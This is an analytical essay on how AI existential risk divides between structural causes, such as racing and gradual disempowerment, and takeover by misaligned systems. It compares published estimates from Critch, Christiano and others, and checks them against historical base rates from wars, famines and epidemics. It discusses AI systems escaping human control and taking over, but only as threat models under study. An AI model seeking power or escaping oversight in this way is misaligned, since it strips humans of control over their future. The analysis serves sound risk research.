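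Greenblatt asked why only one team could survive, and why B should lose much by staying in charge. An aligned AI could pursue power just as hard for B and let the humans decide how to use that power. He also considered a less favourable case, in which alignment isn't solved and the winner takes everything. B starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with all positions equally likely, and spends one month on safety work that has a 50% chance of succeeding. B then has a 1 in 3 chance of winning and a 1 in 6 chance of winning with an aligned AI. If safety took no time, its chance of winning would be 1 in 2.

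Greenblatt regarded this as a one-time loss caused by B's difficulty in aligning its AI. He thought the disagreement was about whether safety sets a developer back once or repeatedly. This matters because, in his example, three one-month delays would leave B with no chance at all. If each new generation of AI needed such a delay, the careful team would keep falling behind its rivals. But if aligned systems could soon align their successors with little effort, the competitive pressure would fade.

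Part of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit says that convincing versions of gradual disempowerment don't require misalignment if "aligned" means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, without resolving conflicts between those wants in an egregiously bad way. They do require it if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after full reflection. Some recent alignment work goes further in that direction and treats whose interests count as part of the problem. If the term is that broad, almost any disempowerment involves misalignment, and the objection is true by definition. But solving alignment would then include solving much of politics, so it would no longer be a separate engineering task.

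People also disagree about what counts as losing. One participant in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* called gradual disempowerment a real problem but not an existential threat by itself, because some human would remain in control. On this view, humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled even if one billionaire killed nearly everyone else and lived on with obedient AI. Another participant found that disgusting and thought it would leave human life and values terribly impoverished. The second participant has the better case, since an existential catastrophe doesn't require everyone to die. But the scenario is still an example of misuse, because the billionaire is an obvious culprit.

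Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, guessed that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also challenged the assumption that people lose by handing decisions to AI. He argued that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so aligned AI might give them more effective control over what happens to them, and refusing its help could be a grave mistake. His argument depends heavily on the AI being aligned and on people being able to tell that it is.

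One reader also criticized the lack of a concrete story, and asked for even a caricature in which each step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems whose values no human endorses, rather than with shareholders or a dictator. The reader wondered why no politician could win an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues for AI gods. One of the paper's authors conceded that it said too little about takeover, and was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it makes takeover more likely, much as a race between developers does. That is a serious reason to study gradual disempowerment, but such a takeover belongs under the competition reading, because misaligned AI still seizes control.

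### Whether accepting extinction is misuse

Critch can avoid the objection that his stories rely on misalignment by blaming people instead of AI. In his story of the two cultures, members of the efficient group don't care whether humanity survives, and their technology serves them well. His later account of successionism relies even more on people who accept human extinction. But people who use obedient AI to bring about a catastrophe look like ordinary misusers, so the objection becomes that the stories rely on misuse.

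*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) gives an example that is harder to classify. Bob's business will thrive if he buys an AI system that plans business strategy and struggle if he doesn't. He suspects that such systems will control everything within several hundred years if everyone buys them, but he buys one anyway. The systems eventually take control and use the resources of the universe for many thriving 21st-century companies, because their only goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name.

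The outcome sounds like misuse because Bob knowingly chose his business over humanity's future, but it also sounds like misalignment because the AI's values prevailed. For the legislators and developers who left the decision to Bob, it may have been an accident. Grace concludes that the outcome required both Bob's choice and the AI's strange values, and that an economy could easily produce this combination. Rohin Shah reached a similar view of the Production Web, which he thought would stop being plausible if either the coordination failure or the alignment failure were removed.

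The outcome of this story depends heavily on the AI being misaligned. If Bob's AI had only Bob's goals, it would still make him rich, and it might still help him outcompete people who need the same resources. But it would have no goal of its own to fill the universe with companies, and after his death it would answer to his heirs. They might treat everyone else badly, but humanity as a whole would lose the future only if the heirs wanted that or something took the AI out of their control.

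Calling Bob a misuser also stretches the word, because he doesn't intend harm and only accepts harm he foresees. If foreseeing harm is enough, then misuse includes driving a petrol car while believing that climate change will be catastrophic, a comparison Grace makes. And if Bob refuses to buy the system, a competitor will probably buy it, so the risk is structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test.

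Some of Critch's successionists want humanity to die out, and anyone who used AI to cause that would be a misuser by any definition. Those who care only about short-term profits are much more like Bob, so the misuse objection is much weaker against stories that rely on them. A government could try to identify and stop a few people who want everyone dead. It couldn't deal with millions of Bobs that way, and would have to change what they are allowed to buy or what they gain by buying it.

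## How overlapping causes are counted, and published estimates

Critch agreed with Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, that the Production Web requires both a coordination failure and an alignment failure. In the same discussion, he told Christiano that the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, and that solving it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment.

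If both failures are necessary, it isn't clear what it would mean for one of them to account for most of the risk. A fire needs both fuel and oxygen, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of it is due to the oxygen. Shah asked which failure researchers should work on, not how to divide the risk between them. He guessed that the answer mattered less for any one person than which topic interested them more, though he leaned towards alignment for technical research. People who say that most of the risk is structural need a way to divide it, and they use different ones.

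### Which label a mixed case gets

David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. He had co-written *ARCHES* with Critch and later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly because other people will bear most of the harm, which he considers normal for any unregulated technology with large side effects. He argues that "accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable, when the developers should have known better and some almost certainly did. He also objects that "misuse" suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world and most people are just selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves.

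Krueger warns that "structural" doesn't mean "without out-of-control AI", and he finds races and cut corners even in Eliezer Yudkowsky's doom scenarios. The large majority of risk that he calls structural therefore includes takeovers by misaligned systems, as long as bad incentives helped bring them about. This is the competition reading of his claim. Someone could also attribute the large majority of the risk to misalignment without contradicting him.

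Several people defended the old labels. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep a distinction between an AI that kills everyone when the people who turned it on didn't want that, and one that does so when they did. He said newcomers tend to assume he means the second even after he has told them many times that he means the first. Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident. He also thought that talking about the people who ran "the AGI code" left out many possible risks, because it assumes such code exists. Shah found that "accident" often implies more blame than "structural" does. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas a structural problem sounds like nobody's fault. Krueger accepted this as a good point about rhetoric, but he worried that readers would then conclude that developers only needed to take more care, and overlook the incentives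 that push them to take less care.

Rob Bensinger proposed a rule for mixed cases. If someone tries to use AI to become a dictator but fails to align it, Bensinger would count the result as an accident, because the person's aims made no difference to the outcome. Krueger could count the same event as structural if the would-be dictator was rushing to beat a rival. A third analyst could agree with both about what happened but call it misuse, because nobody would have run the system without the dictator's plan.

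Sam Clarke, who co-wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, came to doubt that sorting causes in this way was worthwhile. Krueger had objected that the paper treated the Uber crash as partly an accident, because he found it hard to imagine that the engineers didn't realise disabling the emergency brake would make the car less safe. Clarke replied that things go wrong through malice, incompetence, incentives or, often, a complicated mixture of all three. One could call an event structural if it was mostly due to incentives, but Clarke found it unclear what "mostly" meant and thought the labels added confusion.

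A later comment in that discussion borrowed a finer scale from the law. It runs from intending harm, to knowing that harm will follow, to knowing that it might, to failing to foresee harm that one should have foreseen, to causing harm that nobody could have expected. The scale would separate Critch's misanthropes from his short-sighted executives, which the word "misuse" doesn't do. But it grades what people knew, and a firm can be reckless with or without a competitor, so it doesn't measure how much competition contributed.

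### One set of probabilities, several shares

Clarke's doubt is hard to answer for a single event. For probabilities, "mostly" can have an exact meaning, but it can have several.

In an invented example, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if alignment is weak and competition is strong, 4% if alignment is weak but competition is mild, 2% if alignment is good but competition is strong, and zero if neither problem exists.

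In the first of these worlds, solving alignment would cut the risk from 20% to 2%, a 90% reduction. Ending the competition instead would cut it to 4%, an 80% reduction. The two reductions add up to 170% because 14 of the 20 percentage points are present only when both problems are, and each remedy gets full credit for removing them. Krueger and Shulman could therefore both be right. Shulman's claim that good alignment would remove a supermajority of the risk corresponds to the 90% figure, and Krueger's "large majority" corresponds to the 80% figure.

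Under a much stricter rule, competition accounts for only the risk that would remain if alignment were solved. That is 2 points out of 20, or 10%, close to the no-culprit reading.

Critch mentioned a third rule in 2021. He said that if humanity keeps its place, this will be mostly because of progress on bargaining and governance rather than alignment. He suggested defining "mostly because of" by the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint result among those who produced it. You add the causes one at a time, note how much each one raises the total, and average each cause's contribution over every possible order.

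Two causes can be added in two orders. If weak alignment comes first, it raises the risk from 0 to 4%, and competition then adds 16 points. If competition comes first, it raises the risk from 0 to 2%, and weak alignment then adds 18 points. On average, weak alignment adds (4 + 18)/2 = 11 points and competition adds (16 + 2)/2 = 9, which sum to the total risk of 20%.

| Rule | Share for weak alignment | Share for competition |
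|---|---|---|
| Risk the problem would cause by itself | 20% | 10% |
| Shapley value | 55% | 45% |
| Risk that fixing the problem would remove | 90% | 80% |

So competition accounts for 10%, 45% or 80% of the same danger, depending on the counting rule. Only 80% would justify the word "most", and under the rule that produces that figure, weak alignment accounts for even more.

Shapley values add up to the total risk, but they depend on how we list the causes. Suppose that competition consists of rivalry between firms and rivalry between states, and that it becomes strong only if both are present. Averaging over the six possible orders of the three causes gives weak alignment about 8.7 points and each rivalry about 5.7, so competition's combined share rises from 45% to 57%. If either rivalry is enough to make competition strong, the combined share falls to 33%. In every case, the risk of catastrophe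 is 20%, and ending all competition would remove 16 points of it.

The calculation also needs four probabilities. People who publish estimates usually give only the one for the world they expect, and the other three are for worlds that nobody will observe.

### Critch's numbers in 2021 and 2024

In the 2021 discussion, Critch asked Shulman for a percentage and gave two of his own. He estimated at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures will enter a race to the bottom, steadily giving up control over their technology and the safety of its economic activity until humanity goes extinct against its will. He put the chance of a "unipolar" takeover of the world at about 3% at most. He said both estimates had fallen significantly over about three years because computer scientists had begun to discuss bad outcomes more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

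Critch stated the two limits as prices in an imaginary prediction market, where he would buy the first outcome at 10% and sell the second at 3%. Taken at face value, these limits attribute at least 10 of 13 points, or 77%, to the race. His real estimate for the first could have been much higher, since a buying price is only a floor. The two outcomes also leave a lot out, including a terrorist's virus and a takeover by systems from several companies. Shulman raised the last case in his reply, where he thought it quite possible that a robot rebellion would include software from more than one company or country. Critch's 10% may already include some of these rebellions, since cultures that give up control of their technology may well lose it to misaligned systems.

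Three years later, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch put humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at about 15%. He gave a 35% chance of extinction from people losing control of one of the first few AGI systems. He placed 28 of those points on losing control before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040. He gave an additional 50% chance of extinction from industrial dehumanization after AGI arrives, with people dying of pollution, lack of resources or armed conflict. He placed 40 of those points between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050. He asked readers to treat the figures as a forecast they could change.

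Industrial dehumanization therefore accounts for 50 of the 85 percentage points, or about 59%. Humanity would survive the first stage in 65% of futures and die out in the second in 50% of all futures, so if it survived the arrival of AGI, it would still have a 77% chance of dying out.

A reader on LessWrong asked how the two kinds of extinction fit together, since technology powerful enough to kill everyone within a decade would seem to make the slower process redundant. Critch's answer was to assign a catastrophe to the first event that makes it unavoidable. He counts any extinction that follows a loss of control in the 35%, even if it happens through industrial dehumanization, because people can no longer avert the outcome once control is gone. The 50% covers extinctions that happen without any loss of control.

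That rule favours causes that act early. Critch thought that if extinction were complete by 2035, loss of control would probably be the cause, and his dates suggest the same for 2040. Industrial dehumanization accounts for most of his estimated extinction risk only because he looks as far ahead as 2050. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* puts the threats in the same order, calling gradual disempowerment a major problem even in worlds that would have survived the faster threats.

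Counting in sequence also obscures how much preventing each cause would reduce the risk. If every early loss of control were prevented, and the worlds saved this way then faced the same 77% risk from industrial dehumanization as the others, the probability of extinction would fall only from 85% to 77%. Preventing only industrial dehumanization would lower it to 35%. The Shapley value calculated from these figures attributes about 63 of the 85 percentage points, or 75%, to industrial dehumanization, compared with 59% when the causes are counted in sequence.

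The assumption behind that calculation may be wrong, because whatever prevented the first disaster might help with the second. Critch thinks regulation prohibiting fully automated AI research is the main thing that could reduce the risk of losing control, and worldwide coordination to protect industries that serve people is the main thing that could prevent industrial dehumanization. A government able to enforce that regulation might be in a good position to attempt the coordination. Both remedies change the rules for everyone, so if risks are classified by their remedies, nearly all of his 85% might count as structural, including the part he attributes to loss of control.

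If only catastrophes without a culprit count as structural, the structural share could be as high as 59% or close to zero. Critch expects the second stage to happen because a minority of people accept it, so the share depends on whether those people are culprits.

Critch's 2021 and 2024 figures can't be compared directly. The 3% was for a takeover by a single power, whereas the 35% covers any fatal loss of control over an early AGI, however many powers there are. The time horizon also changed, from the end of the century to 2050, and what was described as extinction against humanity's will is now described as a process that Critch calls effectively consensual for a small fraction of people. He clearly became more pessimistic, but because the definitions changed, we can't tell which of the two dangers he changed his mind about more.

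### Christiano's list

Christiano published a more detailed breakdown in 2023, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* turns into diagrams. He gave a 22% chance of AI takeover. Of that, 15% was for AI systems built by humans taking over, and 7% was for futures in which those systems don't take over but build smarter ones, and a takeover follows later. He added 9% for most people dying in some other way around the time powerful AI arrives, for example in a more destructive war or through terrorism. He gave the last 15% to spoiling the future by other means during a period of very fast change, such as "driving ourselves crazy", creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. The total is a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within 10 years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

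In this list too, he counts takeover first and then adds the other causes, which make up 24 of the 46 points, or 52%. That share is surprising because he argued firmly in 2021 that competition among aligned systems was too weak to ruin the future. But the 24 points aren't an estimate of the danger Critch described, since they include terrorism, which is misuse, and may include dystopias that dictators build on purpose. Without the 9% for war and terrorism, 15 points remain, about a third of the total, and even some of those may come from deliberate harm.

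The result also depends on how we classify the 7% of futures in which a later generation of AI takes over after people kept control of every system they built themselves. Someone who thinks competition drives each generation to build the next might count these cases as structural. Everything except a takeover by human-built systems would then account for 31 of 46 points, or 67%. If we count only futures in which most people die within the 10 years, takeover becomes the larger share. Christiano gives these futures a 20% probability, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, so other causes account for 45%.

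He said his estimates were rough, with "0.5 significant figures", and that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his work. He didn't recommend deferring to it, and still less to the others. One reader thought the chance of an irreversibly spoiled future was 80 to 90%.

In the discussion, Christiano also estimated a counterfactual, which is rarer. If nobody tried to avoid takeover, he would put the chance of takeover by human-built systems at about 50% instead of 15%, so he expected realistic efforts to remove about 70% of that risk. The removal rule and the Shapley value require estimates of this kind, though Christiano doubted that "no effort" described a fully coherent alternative. It is hard to imagine firms selling AI that makes no attempt to do what customers want.

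### Other estimates

Another participant replied to Christiano with a rough calculation that started with a 10% chance of misuse causing an existential catastrophe. In the other 90% of cases, the participant gave AI systems a 40% chance of taking over before anyone solved alignment, or 36% overall. The participant then reduced these figures by a third to allow for a 33% chance that the future wouldn't fit any of these categories. The results were 24% for takeover, 31% for doom in total and 36% for a good outcome, with the remaining 33% left as a question mark.

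Takeover makes up about 77% of the doom in this sketch and misuse makes up the rest, leaving nothing for slow structural failure. But the participant gave the question mark a larger share than all of the doom, and a catastrophe caused by interactions among many firms and machines would fit naturally there. A low figure for structural risk may sometimes mean only that the person's categories had no place for it.

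Other guesses give structural causes more weight. In a 2023 forum discussion, one participant put the chance of doom at about 20 to 30%. The participant thought most of it came from failing to cope with complex systems of many AIs and from the economy decoupling from people, because developers would probably solve single-system alignment well enough to prevent a takeover by one system. Another commenter gave roughly 40% to gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy combined, against 10% for a direct takeover once developers had added safeguards. That 40% includes concentration of power, which has clear culprits, as well as gradual disempowerment, which doesn't. Davidson separated the two, and guessed that gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as each of concentration of power and misalignment. If these three are the only possibilities and don't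 overlap, gradual disempowerment makes up about 5% of the total risk.

Some totals don't separate the causes. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, teaches at the University of Toronto and once led a team at Anthropic. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of doom by 2100 at 70 to 80%, where doom means the destruction of much of what humanity values. He was making the case for gradual disempowerment, but his definition of doom also covers a sudden takeover, which would have the same result.

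The table leaves out Duvenaud's total and Critch's 2021 limits. "Other causes" means everything except takeover or loss of control, including misuse and war.

| Estimate | Bad outcome | Takeover or loss of control | Other causes | Share of other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch, 2024 | Extinction by about 2050 | 35% | 50% | 59% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Future irreversibly spoiled within 10 years of powerful AI | 22% | 24% | 52% |
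| Participant who answered Christiano | "Doom", with no date | 24% | 7% | 23% |
| Commenter with the 40% estimate | Takeover, disempowerment or loss of democracy | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Davidson, 2025 | Three kinds of catastrophe, relative size only | 10 parts | 11 parts | 52% |

### What so few estimates can establish

The estimates show that alignment researchers worry about more than rogue AI, and that some well-informed people expect more than half of the danger to come from sources other than takeover. Christiano's list carries particular weight because he was a leading critic of Critch's argument and his own work was on preventing takeover.

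These estimates are much weaker evidence for the size of the structural share. "Other causes" are above half in four of the table's five rows, but an average would mean little because the rows count different outcomes over different periods. The people who gave the estimates also aren't a random sample of experts, since they chose to publish a number. Many of them have argued with one another or written papers together, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

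A large gap between two estimates also doesn't necessarily reflect a large difference in evidence. The participant who gave 20 to 30% pointed out that 20% and 70% are fairly close when expressed as odds, which are 1 to 4 and 7 to 3. Moving from the first to the second requires evidence about nine times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. A few persuasive arguments or good objections could move someone that far in either direction.

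The figures would be more useful if forecasters answered the questions in the invented case. Each could give three probabilities of catastrophe: as things stand, if developers solved single-system alignment but kept racing, and if the race ended but alignment stayed as weak as it is now. Two forecasters who agreed on all three might still disagree about whether the risk was "mostly structural", but they would know they disagreed only about what that phrase means.

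## Wars, famines and epidemics as a base rate

The published estimates rest largely on personal judgement. A forecaster can instead start with a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before, and adjust it for what is new. The events that killed the most people were wars, famines, conquests and epidemics. Accidents with a single machine and attacks by lone killers have killed far fewer. If AI catastrophes resemble earlier ones, most of them should come from failures across whole societies rather than from one faulty system or one malicious user.

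This argument is mostly informal, and its parts come from people who were making other points. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted historians and social scientists to join AI policy because such scholars study how wars and segregation can come about without anyone wanting them, but they didn't count deaths. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, did so in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, which combines Wikipedia's lists into a set of 85 catastrophes: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. Seventeen killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade, all of them famines, wars or epidemics. He left out technological disasters because their death tolls were much smaller.

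Zachary Kallenborn writes that several terrorist organisations and other violent groups have wanted to do existential harm but have been far from capable of it. This is weaker support for the argument than it seems, because people who worry about misuse expect AI to supply the missing capability. The record of past accidents is limited in a similar way, because none involved a machine that could copy itself or resist being switched off.

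### Ten events under two rules

The argument also assumes that wars, famines and epidemics are structural, but whether they are depends on how we classify them. Under an intention rule, an event is structural if nobody meant most of the victims to die. Under a one-actor rule, which follows Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, it is structural if no single person or government could have saved most of the victims.

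| Event | Deaths (millions) | Did anyone intend most of the deaths? | Could one actor have prevented most of them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 8–36 | Yes | Yes |
| Black Death in Europe, 1347–1351 | 25–50 | No | No |
| Conquest of the Americas, from 1492 | 8–100 | No | No |
| Atlantic slave trade | 2–15 | No | No |
| Taiping war, China, 1850–1864 | 20–70 | Yes | Yes |
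| First World War | 15–18 | Yes | Disputed |
| Influenza of 1918 | 17–100 | No | No |
| Second World War | 48–85 | Yes | Yes |
| Bengal famine of 1943 | 2–4 | No | Yes |
| Chinese famine of 1959–1961 | 15–45 | No | Yes |

The ranges for the world wars and the An Lushan rebellion come from Cirillo and Taleb's *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). They warn that the rebellion's toll could be far too high, because it relies on a fall in the tax census count, and the census-takers may simply have stopped coming.

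The other ranges are rough limits from the work of historians and demographers. Estimates of the population of the Americas in 1492 run from about 8 million to more than 100 million, and around nine in ten of those people may have died over roughly the next century, mostly of disease. The low figure for the slave trade covers only deaths at sea. The high figure, above 15 million, comes from *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. In 2002, Johnson and Mueller suggested that the influenza pandemic killed 50 million people and possibly 100 million, but in 2018 Spreeuwenberg and colleagues estimated about 17 million deaths. The historian Frank Dikötter puts the toll of the Chinese famine at 45 million or more, and the lowest demographic estimates are about a third of that.

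The structural share of the deaths is then:

| Rule | All tolls at their lowest | All tolls at their highest |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody intended the deaths | 43% | 60% |
| No single actor could have prevented them, First World War left out | 33% | 51% |
| No single actor could have prevented them, First World War included | 42% | 54% |
| The same, without the two epidemics and the Americas | 15% | 12% |

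So the structural share is about half, but it depends heavily on which death toll estimates are used. Taking the lowest estimates for the structural events and the highest for all the others would lower the 33% in the second row to 17%. The reverse would raise it to 71%.

Disease accounts for most of the structural deaths. Without the epidemics and the conquest of the Americas, the structural share falls to 15% or less, and most of what remains is the First World War. Yet a plague is a poor model of competition between firms or states. Trade and crowding helped the Black Death spread, but the bacterium would have killed many people even in a world without rivalry. Steinhardt lists self-replication among the main drivers of catastrophe and notes that AI can copy itself. A pathogen is therefore at least as good an analogy for an escaped AI system as for a runaway economy.

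The two famines show that a disaster nobody intended isn't necessarily structural, because an identifiable person or government may still have had the power to reduce the deaths. Mao probably didn't want tens of millions of peasants to starve, but he could have reversed the policies that starved them. When his defence minister criticised those policies in 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued them. Historians disagree about how much of the Bengal famine came from wartime inflation and how much from a shortage of rice, but the British government could have shipped more grain.

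This is a serious objection to treating the record as evidence for leaderless processes, and it may apply to the present too. *Who shapes global risk* points out that very few groups have the power and resources to influence events such as a nuclear war. If a handful of governments and company heads have as much control over AI as Mao had over Chinese agriculture, persuading or restraining one of them could matter a great deal.

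The wars can be reinterpreted in the other direction. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* covers 116 mass killings since 1800 with more than 100,000 deaths each, excluding famines it classes as accidental. The ten worst account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths, and fanaticism was a major driver of eight of those ten. One reader argued that as many people would have died without the ideology, and suggested that Germany's grievances after 1918 might have led to another eruption of violence without the Nazis. If that reader is right about the Second World War, and rebellions like those of An Lushan and the Taiping would have broken out under other leaders, then all four wars in the table count as structural and the share rises to about 90%.

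The essay on fanaticism itself finds power-seeking and competition in essentially all the atrocities, so competition is a cause of nearly every one even if fanaticism is a major cause of most.

### The railway timetables of 1914

The First World War is the most instructive case because the technology that supposedly caused it worked as intended. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables", a line Bruno Derrick quotes in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*.

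Continental armies relied on reservists, whom the state had to call up and carry to the frontier by train. A single German corps needed 280 trains, according to HistoryNet. Officers had fixed the schedules in advance, so the plans were hard to change in a crisis. Because Germany could mobilise faster than Russia, the Schlieffen Plan called for most of the army to defeat France while the eastern border was thinly defended. Each day that Russia prepared and Germany waited made the plan less likely to work.

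On 24 and 25 July 1914, the Russian government approved secret measures to speed up a later mobilisation. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, had thought the Russians were bluffing. On 29 July he learned that they had partly mobilised against Austria-Hungary, and at three the next morning he demanded that Austria accept a negotiated settlement. Britain had also begun to offer mediation. Then Russia ordered general mobilisation, which left no time to negotiate. Barbara Tuchman's popular history describes heads of state who tried to back away while "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward."

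*New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) disputes how much this sequence explains. Marc Trachtenberg largely agrees that mobilisation cut the negotiations short, but he adds that military preparations had started them. Germany became interested in a settlement only when war looked likely. We therefore can't assume that the negotiations would have succeeded without the mobilisations. He is also astonished by how little thought any government gave to the terms of a settlement.

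An older argument about blame underlies this. Fritz Fischer held that Germany was mainly responsible, partly because its leaders wanted to fight before Russian rearmament peaked in 1917. Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker largely agree with him in the same forum. Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, whereas France and Russia mobilised because they believed war was coming anyway. If he is right, a different German government would have prevented the war, so the war fails the one-actor test.

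Trachtenberg sees similar thinking on both sides. On 6 August the French president, Raymond Poincaré, feared that Germany might accept an American offer of mediation, because peace would leave Germany as strong as before. If several governments preferred to fight now rather than later, replacing one of them might only have postponed the war.

The Russian general Sergei Dobrorolsky, who ran his army's mobilisation section in 1914, gives evidence for both views. He wrote in 1923 that the war was decided after the meeting of 24 July and that the later telegrams were for show. But he also thought Russia could have avoided war then if two generals of an earlier generation had been in charge.

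The railways left governments some choice. Ham, in *War by train timetable*, writes that stopping the trains once they had left would have been hard but "not technically impossible". Van Evera (1984), in *Cult of the Offensive*, argues that railways, machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders, while Europeans increasingly believed that attackers had the advantage. On that account, a false belief about technology created much of the pressure to move first. The same could happen with AI if governments wrongly believed that the first to build a powerful system would win everything. In that case, better information might do more good than a treaty.

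A process can pass the one-actor test at the end yet fail it when the test is applied to earlier decisions. When Robert Jervis teaches the prisoner's dilemma, students occasionally ask who put the prisoners in that position. The same question applies to July 1914. German officers had chosen the Schlieffen Plan years before the crisis, and a different plan might have removed a pressure that nobody could remove in the last week of July.

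"Disputed" is a fair label for the First World War in the table, and its death toll is small enough that classifying it differently changes the structural share by only three to nine percentage points. Attributing the Second World War to the causes of the First would have a much larger effect, since counting both wars as structural would raise the share to about 70%. Cirillo and Taleb accept that most of the causes of the Second World War are related to the First, but they think it naive to suppose that the number of people killed in 1944 depended on the number killed in 1917.

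### Why averages mislead

Cirillo and Taleb studied 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. They used a parameter, ξ, to measure how quickly large wars become rarer as the death toll rises. For the largest wars, the chance of exceeding a given toll is roughly proportional to that toll raised to the power −1/ξ. They estimated ξ at about 1.5, which makes a war ten times as deadly about a fifth as likely. The bigger war therefore adds about twice as much to the expected number of deaths.

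When ξ is above 1, the distribution has no finite average, because ever larger wars keep pushing it up. But no war can kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb capped the toll at the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion. They also scaled up past tolls to match that population. Among wars with more than 145,000 rescaled deaths, the historical average was 17.7 million, while their estimate of the true average was 36.9 million, about twice as high. The historical average is too low because the data are unlikely to include the rarest and worst wars.

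Wars that kill more than 5 million people have come about 93 years apart on average, with a typical deviation of 114 years, so several decades without one are weak evidence that the world has become safer. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller likewise found no long-term decline in how far wars escalate once they begin. Cirillo and Taleb say the data support neither a rise nor a fall in the danger of war. A critic in an online discussion of their paper complained that they would treat both war and peace as proof of risk, which would be a fair complaint if they had claimed the danger was rising.

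Ten events are too few for a stable average under these conditions. Human extinction would kill more than 8 billion people, over 15 times the sum of the highest tolls in the table. A single event of that size would determine the structural share by itself, whatever its cause.

### Extinction and more capable actors

None of these events came close to causing human extinction. No war in Cirillo and Taleb's data killed more than 19% of humanity. This should reassure us only a little, since any people able to examine their past must have survived it. But it means that events that killed a few per cent of the world's population may have different causes from one that would kill everyone.

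Steinhardt therefore looked at extinctions of other species too. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, around 34% of mammal species died out, compared with about 4% expected at the usual rate. Drawing on a review, he attributes much of this to humans, with climate change as a contributing cause. Predators seldom exterminate their prey, because their own numbers fall as the prey becomes scarce. But humans could eat many foods, so they kept hunting a species as it disappeared. They also hunted in groups and used tools.

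The extinction of the mammoths is the nearest thing in Steinhardt's data to a meeting with a more capable actor, and it fits both accounts of AI risk. It was a takeover by a cleverer species, but it was also structural, since the hunters didn't plan the extinction and one hunter staying home would have changed nothing. Habitat destruction, which Steinhardt finds to be the largest driver of extinctions now, resembles the end of Critch's Production Web. Either way, the animals' fate depended on a more capable group that had no need to keep them alive, and the history of human wars provides little evidence about that situation.

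Human history contains takeovers of one people by another. A reader of *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that collects historical parallels for the dangers of superintelligence, remarked that "mere humans" have carried out many. The conquest of the Americas is one, although it counts as structural in the table. Someone who expects an AI takeover could cite its deaths as evidence, because the newcomers had better weapons and carried diseases to which the inhabitants had no immunity. A forecaster can also choose reference classes for takeover from the start, as Freitas-Groff (2023) did for extinction or takeover by superhuman AI. He describes the work as rough and non-academic, and he had to make several subjective choices about what to include.

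The historical record may also understate the damage structural failure could do. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that slow institutions and limited human abilities once gave societies a margin of error, so they could live with inconsistent values and rules without collapsing. It argues that advanced AI would remove that margin by speeding everything up. If so, pressures that led to wars or famines in the past could do more damage in future, though historical data can't confirm this prediction.

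The record of wars, famines and epidemics justifies some doubt about scenarios in which the failure of one device kills everyone, because the largest death tolls have involved large groups of people or something that spread by itself. It is also a reason to look beyond immediate causes, since the Black Death killed populations that famine had already weakened. It is much weaker support for the claim that structural causes account for most AI risk, because the share of past deaths with structural causes depends heavily on epidemics and on how a few wars are classified.

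Steinhardt estimated that a catastrophe killing 10% of humanity happens about once in 500 years, which implies a 5% chance over 25 years. He then added 10 percentage points for AI because it can copy itself, adapt quickly and coordinate, and may seek power. Only a third of his 15% forecast therefore came from the historical rate, and the rest came from his beliefs about AI.

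## Climate change as a model of harm without a single culprit

Zwetsloot and Dafoe list climate change among the bad outcomes that can happen without anyone wanting them. No government could stop it alone, whereas in most past wars and famines some government could have saved most of the victims. People burn fuel for heat, transport and electricity. The resulting warming comes years later and falls mostly on others, and decades of warnings haven't stopped it. Those who use climate change as a model for AI expect firms and states to behave the same way, each gaining a little by adding to a harm that none of them intends.

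Fossil fuels will release about 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, according to Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). That is 0.4% less than in 2025, partly because of an oil shock from the conflict in Iran. But Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Total emissions, including those from deforestation and other land-use changes, are still rising, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

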